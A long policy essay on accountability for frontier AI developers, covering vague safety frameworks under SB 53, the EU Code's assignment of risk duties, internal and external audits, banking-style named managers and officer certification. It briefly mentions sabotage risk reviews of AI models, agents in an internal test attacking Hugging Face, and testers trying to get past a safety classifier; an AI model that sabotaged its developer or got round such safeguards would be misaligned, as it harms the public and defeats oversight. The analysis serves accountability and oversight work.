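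An early dispute under SB 53 was about this kind of wording. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity. Controlplane Labs' *They Asked for Regulation* presents the release as the law's first test, and says OpenAI had published its Preparedness Framework to comply with SB 53. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, which the framework required at that risk level. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and called the framework's wording ambiguous. Whichever reading is right, OpenAI could not have used ambiguity as a defence if the wording had been precise.

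Anyone outside OpenAI would also have found it hard to settle the matter. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. A vague promise makes each of these less useful, because an employee who sees something worrying can't be sure it is a violation.

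Making a precise promise is less risky for a company than it seems, because the company can amend a promise that turns out to be a mistake. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. But easy amendment also makes a precise promise less valuable to everyone else. Read literally, the 30-day rule might allow a company to change its framework, release a model under the new version and explain the change afterwards.

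Another reply is that a framework can be too vague to comply. The laws require a company to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, and penalise it for failing to publish a "compliant document". An attorney general could argue that a framework with no usable threshold fails this requirement. New York's version would make that argument easier, because it requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic and lets the responsible state office write further rules. No court has yet decided how specific a framework must be.

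The EU Code also pushes the same companies to be specific. A developer that has defined a measurable tier for the AI Office would look evasive if it told Californians it had no way to define one. Stelling and colleagues add that when one company publishes detailed thresholds, others have a harder time claiming that detail is impractical. Customers and investors may also read the frameworks to judge the risks they are taking on.

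The laws were supposed to make developers' promises reliable. The evidence so far suggests that they have made frameworks longer and more complete, but not precise, so the promises are not yet much easier to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published a month after SB 53 took effect, found that frameworks typically lacked the quantitative risk thresholds used in sectors such as aviation and nuclear power. In July the Future of Life Institute credited five developers with fuller frameworks, but found that these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and clear authority over decisions. Neither finding proves that the law caused the vagueness, since SaferAI had found the same weakness in the frameworks of 2025, before the state laws applied. Some of the vagueness also reflects real uncertainty about how to measure these risks.

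Companies have also put some of their promises in documents that the law does not make binding. Anthropic's compliance framework is separate from its voluntary policy, which contained the pledge to pause that the company dropped in February 2026. SB 53 was already in force but did not prevent this, because the pledge was not in the document that the law made binding. OpenAI took a similar step in May 2026. According to Mondaq's account of the Illinois law, it released a Frontier Governance Framework, written to fit the requirements of all three states, on the day the Illinois House passed its bill.

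This separation may encourage a company to write a more ambitious voluntary policy, since it knows that a missed target will not lead to a lawsuit. The ban on misleading statements still applies to what the company claims about that policy. But readers may mistake the voluntary policy for the binding document. A company could reduce this confusion by marking which of its promises the state can enforce.

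Legislators could deal with vagueness more directly by setting minimum standards for what a framework must promise. On 18 November 2026 California published recommendations for new legislation that include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Such standards would stop companies from making compliance easier by promising less, but they would also remove some of the flexibility that made SB 53 acceptable to the industry, and somebody would have to keep them up to date.

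## Who inside the company should answer for an assessment?

The frontier AI laws place their duties on companies, but only people can read a test log or refuse to approve a release. At a large developer, many people share that work. Suppose six teams each contribute one part of a safety assessment, each part has a 95% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The chance that all six parts are right is about 74%. Each team can honestly report that it is confident, and nobody will notice the lower figure unless it is somebody's job to combine the parts.

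British banks had a similar problem around the financial crisis of 2008. A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", as quoted in the *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.

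### Commitment 8 of the EU Code

The EU has the most detailed rules on how an AI developer should divide this responsibility. Under Commitment 8 of the safety chapter of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign the Code agree to assign four duties for "systemic" risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Systemic risks are the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

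Oversight means supervising the whole process of assessing and reducing risk, and the Code suggests giving it to a board committee. Ownership means managing the risks themselves and responding to serious incidents. It goes to executives who also run the work that creates the risks, such as the head of research, and they can delegate parts of it to the managers of particular projects. Support and monitoring includes carrying out risk assessments. At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, should have this duty and must not also run research or product development. Assurance means telling the board whether the whole process is adequate. A chief audit executive could do this, with help from an internal audit unit and, where appropriate, outside auditors.

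The Code makes the head of research the owner of the risks that research creates, because that person can change how the company trains a model. A risk officer without that power could only object. A second executive, who has no product to launch, oversees how the head of research manages the risks. Banks divide responsibility in much the same way.

A company that follows this arrangement is presumed to have met the requirement to define responsibilities, though it can organise itself differently. Smaller companies can assign oversight to a single board member. The board must also make sure that people with these duties get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Commitment 8 also calls for a healthy risk culture, and one suggested sign of this is an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns.

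The main gap in Commitment 8 is that individuals face no consequences for failing in these duties. It doesn't require the head of research to sign anything, and if the process fails, the AI Office deals with the company.

### What an internal audit can check

Internal audit is a unit inside the company that examines whether its controls work and reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks. It is standard at listed companies and banks. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, examine how it could work at an AI developer, building on an earlier proposal by the researcher Jonas Schuett. They divide the work into three levels:

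| Level | Example of a question for the auditors | How fast the answer goes stale | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how the model really behaves? | Fast | High | High |
| Systems around the model | Would the company notice someone copying unreleased weights, and could it stop them? | At a medium pace | Medium | Medium |
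| Governance | Did the right people approve the release, with the right information? | Slowly | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the reasons for them are plausible. People find new ways to get past a model's safeguards every month, so findings about those safeguards soon go out of date. Checking the safeguards also requires specialists, who are scarce. By contrast, a company seldom changes who may approve a release, and an auditor can check this through interviews and documents.

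An audit of governance alone is the cheapest kind, but it can also be the most misleading. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for incidents, but had failed to patch a known flaw in its software. Auditors who examined only its governance might have approved of the documents. Auditors who examine only a company's systems may learn that it would catch a successful attack on its safeguards, but not how often such attacks succeed.

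Audits are also hard to time. Most companies audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appeared roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit of one model's tests would cover fewer than one release in three. A rapid review, which gives more limited assurance, takes six to eight weeks, or up to about half the interval between releases. They conclude that annual audits suit governance and stable systems. They would add reviews after an incident or when a model crosses a capability threshold, and continuous automated checks for systems such as access logs.

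The hardest choice is between access and independence. The company's own auditors work behind its security controls, so they can examine model weights, internal messages and incident records without sending any of them outside the company. They also learn which procedures staff ignore. But outsiders may not trust a company's audit of itself. The people with the necessary skills often come from the safety team, so they could be auditing controls they helped to design unless the company imposes a waiting period. An outside firm looks more independent, but the company must either share its most dangerous secrets with the firm or limit what it can see.

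Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement in which a permanent chief audit executive plans the work, reports to the board and brings in specialists. They cite METR's review of an Anthropic report on whether its models might sabotage their developer. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and rated how strong the evidence was for each. This protected Anthropic's secrets but left METR dependent on Anthropic to answer truthfully. An internal auditor with access to the underlying records could have checked the answers.

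Auditors who cannot see technical or operational records should say so and offer only limited assurance. Without those records, they can confirm that a company designed a sensible control but not that anybody uses it. Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence in late 2025 that any audit of a frontier developer had covered its governance as a whole, so the case for internal audit still rests on experience in other industries.

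### Named managers in British banking

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime tries to make sure that somebody takes responsibility for a financial firm's decisions. It began in March 2016 for banks and later covered insurers and most other financial firms. People in the most senior roles, including chief executives, heads of operations and the chairs of important board committees, need a regulator's approval before they start. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm must produce a map showing how its managers' responsibilities fit together.

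When something goes wrong in a manager's area, the regulator asks whether the manager took "reasonable steps" to prevent it. An early version of the law would have made managers prove that they had, but Parliament changed this before the regime fully took effect, so the regulator now has to prove that they hadn't.

A case at TSB, a British bank, shows how the test works. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' records to a new IT platform, and many customers lost access to their accounts. In its *Final Notice* (2023), the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620, after a 30% discount for settling. He had told the board that the supplier running the platform was ready. The PRA found that he had not made sure TSB kept reassessing the supplier's ability, had not obtained enough assurance from the supplier, and had not thought hard enough about whether to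 investigate further before reassuring the board.

Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* points out that the finding concerned Abarca's own assurance, so the case did not settle when a manager answers for the failings of subordinates. A head of safety at an AI developer could be in a similar position to Abarca. Before a dangerous test, for instance, a contractor might confirm that the test cannot reach the internet. Passing this on to the board without asking how the contractor knew would be hard to call a reasonable step.

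The PRA's evaluation was favourable. It surveyed a sample of 140 firms, and about 95% of those that answered thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. Around 70% of the PRA's own supervisors said it had helped them to hold individuals to account. The PRA concedes that the firms' answers call for caution because it regulates them, and Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, adds that the survey covered less than 10% of the financial institutions in the regime. The Banking Standards Board's survey of bank employees is more independent. In 2016, 58% of them agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, and 66% agreed in 2019. The improvement is modest, and the regime may not have been its only cause.

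Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* reports a survey by the banks' trade association, in which 60 senior managers described more caution about risk. There was less sign of change among other staff. Australia introduced similar rules for bank executives. *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* used a survey and 41 interviews at 15 organisations there, and found that executives felt more accountable and managed risks more actively. All of this evidence comes from people's reports about themselves or their colleagues. It does not show that banks with named managers fail less often, which would be very hard to measure because large failures are rare.

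Punishment under the regime is also rare. By October 2020, after about four and a half years, firms had notified the PRA 16 times that they had disciplined senior managers for conduct breaches. With about 7,850 senior management roles, that is roughly one notification a year for every 2,200 roles. The PRA called the number of notifications modest. It had opened investigations into 26 individuals since 2016, but most of the completed cases concerned older rules.

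The regime's supporters can reply that it works mainly by making people careful in advance. Supervisors now ask which manager is responsible for fixing a problem, and some firms told the PRA they arrange better handovers between executives. Other rules also support the regime. *When the music stops* (Oliveira, Walters and Zamil, 2023) compared how six jurisdictions hold bank executives accountable. According to a summary published by the BIS, an institution owned by central banks, all six support individual accountability to some degree with conduct rules for all staff, guidance on pay and protection for whistleblowers. An AI law that copied only the statements of responsibilities might achieve less.

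HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) announced that the government and regulators want to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability. Most of the complaints it reports are about the rule that firms must certify less senior staff as fit for their jobs every year. Large firms described carrying out thousands of assessments, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. The government plans to remove this requirement from the statute and let regulators replace it with lighter rules. It also wants to let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator, without waiting for approval. Approval could be slow, though the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, notes that the PRA recently decided 98% of applications within two months.

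The British experience therefore supports putting a few powerful people under strict duties much more than it supports certifying everybody below them. A frontier developer has far fewer products than a bank, so a handful of named managers might be enough.

### Executives who certify the accounts

The United States dealt with executives who claimed not to know about false accounts by making them sign for their companies' financial reports. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron, an energy company, and WorldCom, a telephone company. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify that they have read each annual and quarterly report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the company's internal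 controls and state that they have evaluated them and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers.

Section 906 adds criminal penalties. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the offence was wilful. Executives therefore commonly ask the managers below them to sign certificates for their own divisions, and those managers ask their staff to do the same.

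Studies of the first certifications disagree about how much investors learned from them. In the summer of 2002 the securities regulator ordered the heads of almost 950 large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found that share prices hardly reacted, whether or not a company certified on time, which suggests that investors already knew which companies to trust. But Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that shares in 42 bank holding companies rose when their executives certified. She had expected certification to be more valuable for banks because outsiders find their finances hard to judge. Outsiders also find an AI developer's safety tests hard to judge, so her result may be more relevant.

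American companies corrected their published accounts increasingly often until about 2006, and much less often afterwards. We would expect this pattern if closer checks first uncovered old errors and then prevented new ones. But the same law also created a regulator for auditors and required new reviews of internal controls, so we cannot attribute the whole change to the signatures.

Gathering enough evidence to sign an assessment safely can be expensive. Section 404 of the Act requires companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting every year, and larger companies must also have an auditor examine those controls. In a survey published by the securities regulator in 2009, these larger companies reported spending an average of about $2.3 million a year to comply. That would be less than 0.5% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold at which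 the state AI laws impose their full duties. But good evidence for a safety assessment might cost much more, because there is no equivalent of the ledgers that an accountant can reconcile.

The criminal penalties have been hard to use against the people at the top. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive to face charges under the certification rule. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005. He said his subordinates had deceived him.

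### Proposals for AI developers

California nearly adopted officer certification for AI. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. It would also have required them to designate senior staff to ensure that employees and contractors followed the company's safety protocol. An earlier draft required the officer to sign under penalty of perjury, but legislators dropped that after AI companies objected. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly because it targeted models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. Its successor, Senate Bill 53, only requires a company to describe its internal governance and does not require an officer's signature.

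The British banking regime applies to AI only when financial firms use it. Corporate Compliance Insights' *AI governance is becoming named accountability* reports that UK regulators once asked whether AI needed its own senior manager responsibility, and that most feedback opposed creating one. Existing managers already answered for their areas, including any AI in them. At a frontier developer, AI is the whole business, so there is more reason to specify who answers for which part. But neither the EU nor any of the three states with frontier AI laws requires a regulator to approve the person in charge of safety.

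### What directors must watch

A company's directors have their own legal duty to make a good-faith effort to oversee it. Most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, and the state's courts have recognized this duty since the *Caremark* case of 1996. Shareholders can sue directors who set up no system for learning about serious problems, or who set one up and then consciously ignored its warnings. Showing that the directors were careless or made a bad business decision isn't enough.

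For years, such claims almost always failed. Then in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had spread a deadly infection. The company had complied with food-safety rules on paper, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. The court held that directors must try to monitor the risks central to the business. In 2021 a Delaware court allowed a similar claim over the 737 MAX, because Boeing's board had no system of its own for monitoring aircraft safety. The case settled for $237.5 million. A 2023 decision extended the duty to officers, within their own areas of responsibility.

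A frontier developer whose board never discussed catastrophic risk would risk such a suit. The new AI laws strengthen the claim, because Delaware courts are more willing to fault directors for ignoring legal duties than for taking business risks. But a board can meet the standard fairly easily by forming a committee, meeting regularly and responding to warnings. The duty also protects the company and its shareholders rather than the public. Somebody harmed by a model could not sue under it, and any damages would go to the company.

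OpenAI's directors have further obligations. OpenAI began as a non-profit, so when it wanted to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who protect charitable assets. They agreed not to object in October 2025, on conditions that included several about safety:

- On safety and security, the directors of the for-profit company may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to make advanced AI benefit humanity, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
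- The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the whole group develops and releases models, and can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the for-profit company.
- The non-profit keeps the power to appoint and remove the for-profit company's directors.

The power to halt a release goes well beyond Delaware's ordinary rules. It is also more specific than Commitment 8, which asks for a committee to oversee risk but doesn't require that the committee be able to stop anything. The arrangement's main weakness is that most of the non-profit's directors at the time also sat on the for-profit board, so largely the same people were supposed to check one another. The committee also depends on managers for the right information. These conditions apply only because of OpenAI's unusual history. An attorney general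 would have no comparable leverage over a developer that had always been an ordinary company.

### A responsibility map for one release

Suppose that Larch, the invented model from the comparison of California and the EU, has reached its developer's danger tier for biology, so the release depends on its safeguards. Outside testers attack the biology classifier 300 times and never get past it. The company could set out the release decision on a single page, using the four duties in Commitment 8:

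| Who | Duty | What the person signs | Evidence the person must have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of evaluations | Ownership, delegated | The file contains every planned test, with all results and any departures from the plan | Dated test plan, raw results, outside testers' comments |
| Head of safeguards | Ownership, delegated | Customers will get the same safeguards that the outsiders attacked | Attack results, record of every change since |
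| Head of product | Ownership | The launch covers only the users and uses in the assessment | Launch plan, access rules |
| Chief risk officer | Support and monitoring | The remaining risk is, in my judgement, within our limit; objections from staff are attached | Whole file, conversations with those who objected |
| Chief executive | Ownership | I accept the remaining risk and approve the release | Risk officer's statement, objections, list of what is still unknown |
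| Chair of the board's safety committee | Oversight | The committee had five working days to question the file and chose not to stop the release | Whole file, managers' answers to the committee |
| Head of internal audit | Assurance | Nothing before release; within eight weeks, a report to the committee on whether the evidence supported each signature | Sample of original records, interviews |

Two days before the launch, customers testing Larch complain that it refuses harmless biology questions, and an engineer loosens the classifier. The testers have time for only 30 new attacks, and all of them fail. Both the earlier report and the new one could truthfully state that no attack succeeded, but the earlier 300 failures made a success rate above about 1% unlikely, while 30 failures only make a rate above about 10% unlikely.

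The head of safeguards now has to delay the launch or sign a statement that gives the weaker figure. If she signs the original statement without looking at the record of changes, she hasn't taken reasonable steps, even if no harm follows. If the engineer kept the change out of the record, she probably has taken reasonable steps, and the engineer should answer for it. If she reports the weaker figure and the chief executive launches anyway, he has knowingly accepted the extra risk.

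### Scapegoats, paperwork and unsettled science

One objection to naming a responsible person is that companies will protect themselves by blaming a middle manager. After the 737 MAX crashes, American prosecutors charged only one individual, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The congressional investigation had described failures by Boeing's management and the regulator that one pilot could hardly have caused.

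The best protection is to match responsibility to power. A head of safeguards who can't delay a launch shouldn't answer for it, and the chief executive, who controls the budget and the schedule, should always have to sign the assessment. The company must remain responsible too. According to Credit Connect's *Former TSB Executive fined over Senior Manager conduct rule breach* (2023), regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million for the failed migration, about 600 times what Abarca, the former executive, paid. Written objections also help, because they let managers prove later that they warned against a release.

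The British reforms show that paperwork is also a real worry. Managers who fear blame may collect documents to protect themselves and spend less time looking for problems. Keeping the list of signatories short limits this, and so does asking each of them to confirm a specific fact instead of giving a general assurance. But preparing the supporting evidence would still take considerable work, and the few specialists who run the tests would have to do much of it. If a company releases a new model every few weeks, this could become a serious burden unless minor updates can reuse earlier evidence.

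The objection that the science is unsettled is harder to answer. An accountant who signs a company's accounts relies on rules about what counts as revenue. There are no comparable rules for deciding whether a model would help a novice build a weapon, and experts shown the same model can disagree sharply. A careful person might therefore refuse to sign, which would leave the job to somebody less careful.

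Supporters reply that the signatory vouches for the process, not the outcome. Abarca's fine is an example, since the PRA faulted the steps he took before reassuring the board. A head of evaluations can know whether the company ran every planned test, even if nobody knows for certain what the results mean.

This answers part of the objection, but a signature that covered only the process would provide little assurance, because a company could follow a weak testing plan perfectly and everyone could still sign truthfully. Executives who certify accounts also vouch, to the best of their knowledge, for what the report contains. An AI developer's signatories could do something similar by treating facts and judgements separately. They would answer for whether the results were complete and accurate, and for whether they honestly held their judgements and had reasonable grounds for them, but they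 would not promise that the model could never cause a catastrophe.

Somebody still has to decide what counts as reasonable grounds. In banking, regulators and courts have worked this out over many cases, but there have been almost none in AI. Early signatories would work under uncertain rules, which is a good reason to begin with modest penalties for honest mistakes and strict ones for concealment. The case for having a signatory still holds, because the company releases the model with or without one, and somebody inside it has already decided that the evidence is good enough.

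### Who answers in the companies' own frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU Code. The directors of the Irish company oversee systemic risk for EU purposes.

This helps a regulator decide which company to fine, but it doesn't identify who decides that a model is safe enough. The framework states that a model "may be approved" if the remaining risk is acceptable, without specifying who approves it. It names several officers, including the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer and the general counsel, but only as people who may propose changes to the framework. The legal department oversees those changes, and material ones go to the Irish board and to the foundation's Safety and Security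 Committee.

The framework covers oversight reasonably well when measured against Commitment 8. It mentions legal and compliance reviews, but it doesn't identify an executive who owns the risks, another who monitors them independently of product work, or an internal audit unit. The Code doesn't require a company to publish all of this. OpenAI calls the document a public summary of its EU framework, so the AI Office may have received more.

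OpenAI clearly sets out who makes release decisions in its voluntary Preparedness Framework, but the newer document it wrote for regulators only refers readers to that framework. In the framework's April 2025 version, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether to release a model and accepts the remaining risk. The board's safety committee can reverse the decision.

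Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer since its first policy in 2023. Under the version it adopted in October 2024, this officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether the company had met its safety standards, and shared the decision with the board before going ahead. This comes closest to the British model, because two identifiable people share the decision and neither can claim that the other was in charge. But Anthropic chooses the officer without needing a regulator's approval.

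Other developers' 2025 frameworks were less specific about which individuals were responsible. Microsoft's framework gave the final decision to executive officers "or their delegates". G42's relied on a governance board that included its general counsel and its head of technology risk, and xAI's provided for a "risk owner" for each major kind of danger. Google DeepMind's framework listed three internal councils, joined by "and/or", that might approve a plan for dealing with a dangerous capability, so a reader could not tell in advance which council would have to answer for the plan.

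## Who checks the company's assessment, and what keeps the checker independent?

Managers who sign a safety assessment are vouching for the company that pays them. An outside checker can correct for this conflict of interest, but the value of the check depends on what it covers. A compliance audit establishes whether a company followed its own safety framework, while an adequacy assessment establishes whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, whatever the company promised.

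### How a company can pass one check and fail the other

Novices planning a biological weapon completed 20% of the steps without Larch, the invented model from the earlier examples, and 35% with it. Suppose Larch's developer made three promises in its framework, and two outside firms examine the same records, one for compliance and one for adequacy.

| Promise in the framework | Compliance auditor | Adequacy assessor |
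|---|---|---|
| Test how much each model helps novices | Kept: the company ran a trial and filed the results | Too weak: participants had two days, but someone building a weapon could take months |
| Add safeguards if the help is "significant" | Kept: managers discussed the gain and recorded why they thought it was small | Wrong decision: novices with Larch completed 75% more steps than those without it |
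| Let outsiders attack the safeguards before release | Kept: an outside team made 30 attempts, and all failed | Too weak: 30 failures are compatible with a true success rate of almost 10% |

The developer can truthfully announce that an independent firm found no violations, even though the adequacy assessor would advise against releasing Larch. Conversely, a developer that promised outside testers 20 working days but gave them 15 has broken its framework, even if its safeguards are excellent.

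Compliance audits produce findings that a company can predict and a court can rely on, because two competent auditors who read the same minutes should agree on whether a meeting took place. But adequacy is a matter of judgement, and a company could fairly object if a private firm blocked its product over an opinion that another firm might not share.

But a compliance audit is less useful when the company's promises are vague or weak. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have established which safeguards the company had applied, but not what the ambiguous wording in its framework required. If auditors check only whether companies keep their promises, companies have another reason to promise little.

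### What counts as an audit

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to verify a developer's safety and security claims and also evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, including the law, industry best practices and the company's own policies. Miles Brundage, who led the paper, used to work at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes this kind of audit. Several co-authors work for organisations that could sell audits, so they have an interest in a larger market for them.

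Under their definition, auditors need "deep, secure access to non-public information", so a researcher who tests a public chatbot is not auditing its developer. A company's internal audit unit doesn't meet the definition either, as they don't consider it independent enough to reassure outsiders on its own.

They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a finding about one model can be correct but misleading. A developer may use a riskier version of the model internally than the one it sells. It may change a safety classifier after the audit, or connect a model that behaves well in conversation to tools that let it do harm. Its public service may be secure while its unreleased weights are easy to steal. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents in an internal test, so an audit limited to OpenAI's public products could have missed the danger.

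### Four levels of assurance

An audit can take three weeks or several years, and the word "audit" alone doesn't tell a reader which. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs in this table are their rough estimates.

| Level | Time | What auditors can use | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
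| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of key models; samples of training and test logs; full safety cases; staff from several teams | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; constant monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
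| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The level describes how confident the auditors are, not how well the company did, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

The biggest practical difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is how far the auditors rely on the company's word. An AAL-1 auditor might test Larch for three weeks and report finding no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat some of the company's own tests and check that customers get the same model the auditors examined. If the company had loosened a classifier after the tests, an AAL-2 auditor would have a good chance of noticing.

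At AAL-3, auditors would follow major training runs and releases as they happened, and their certification would lapse automatically when something important changed. AAL-4 is for situations where the auditor must assume the company is actively cheating. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from arms control and think it could one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety.

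They recommend AAL-1 now as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment soon. These dates are guesses. Even AAL-2 has an important gap, because its auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the records they sample are representative. Auditors working this way at Boeing would have learned about the test pilot's slow reaction in the simulator only if that result was in their sample.

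### Why present testing falls short

Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside testing as of December 2025 and concluded that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist. Most evaluators had only the same access as any customer. Developers negotiated confidential contracts with evaluators who had more, and could influence when a test took place, what it covered and whether anyone published the result. Some model reports mentioned outside evaluators without naming them.

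Financial auditors also depend on the companies they examine, but the law requires the audits, professional standards govern the work, and in the United States a public board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. AI evaluators had none of these protections, and they could lose access to the next model if they wrote a critical report. They usually tested at a single point in time and focused on the model itself. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

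Existing tests have still been useful. Government institutes in Britain and the United States found problems that developers fixed before releasing their models. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report counts as one of the first AAL-1 audits. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that work at this level wouldn't qualify as an audit by the standards of some other industries.

Outside safety evaluation of frontier AI is limited mainly by a shortage of people. By one estimate, only a few hundred people worldwide do this work full-time, many of them for governments. Money is a smaller obstacle for large developers. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

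### The annual audit in Illinois

Under Illinois's Senate Bill 315, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or within 90 days of reaching that size. According to National Law Review (2026), the auditor must have demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts of interest.

The audit report must evaluate whether the company substantially complied with the Act and assess its internal controls. The Act requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditors must check that too. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* describes the audit's purpose as verifying compliance with that framework and notes that some industry groups opposed the requirement.

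This makes it mainly a compliance audit. An assessment of internal controls goes somewhat deeper, because the auditor has to check whether the company has a dependable process for keeping its promises. If a developer promises to review every important change to a model, for example, the auditor could examine whether engineers can bypass the review. But a company that dependably applied a weak threshold would still pass.

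Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and submit both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Publication is the strongest part of the arrangement because it lets other experts compare the auditor's reasons with the company's claims. Its value will depend on what the company redacts, since it could hide an embarrassing weakness by calling it a security secret.

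The law leaves the developer to find its own auditor. A rule against financial conflicts can exclude an auditor who owns shares in the company, but it can't easily exclude one who hopes to be rehired next year.

### What California's bills became

California approved two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires a frontier developer to have an audit. Senate Bill 813 originally gave private checkers a much bigger role. According to the history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and withdraw certification from those that fell short. Certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits.

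Legislators later replaced the certifying bodies with independent verification organisations, private auditors that a new state commission would designate. A 2026 version, described in a California Assembly analysis, covered both audits of whether an AI system complied with state law and assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The latter would have allowed adequacy assessments, but the final law defines a covered audit only as an examination of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

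The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria for designating these organisations and procedures for suspending them by January 2028. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess the risks of an AI system, so the law still addresses some of the expertise needed to judge adequacy. But the law explicitly doesn't require any developer to hire a designated organisation, and it doesn't treat designation as the state's endorsement of an AI system.

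The law lets a designated organisation accept reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, as most auditors already do, but the payment can't depend on the result. The organisation still has an incentive to keep the company happy, because even when this year's fee is fixed, next year's contract may still be open.

Assembly Bill 1405 regulates the auditors. From January 2029, anyone who wants to offer or conduct a covered audit must first join a public state registry. According to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must not audit their own work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also must not assign someone to audit work that person was materially responsible for at the company within the past 12 months.

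Auditors face a weaker restriction on moving in the other direction, to the company they audit. They may not seek or negotiate a job there while they are taking part in the audit, but they may do so as soon as their work on it ends. An earlier version of the law would have barred them from taking a job with the company for 12 months afterwards. The law also treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, which makes it easier for the large accounting firms to enter the market.

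An audit report under AB 1405 must state what the auditors examined, what they couldn't see, which deficiencies they found and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. The auditor must sign it and keep the supporting records for at least ten years. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company, whereas Illinois requires publication.

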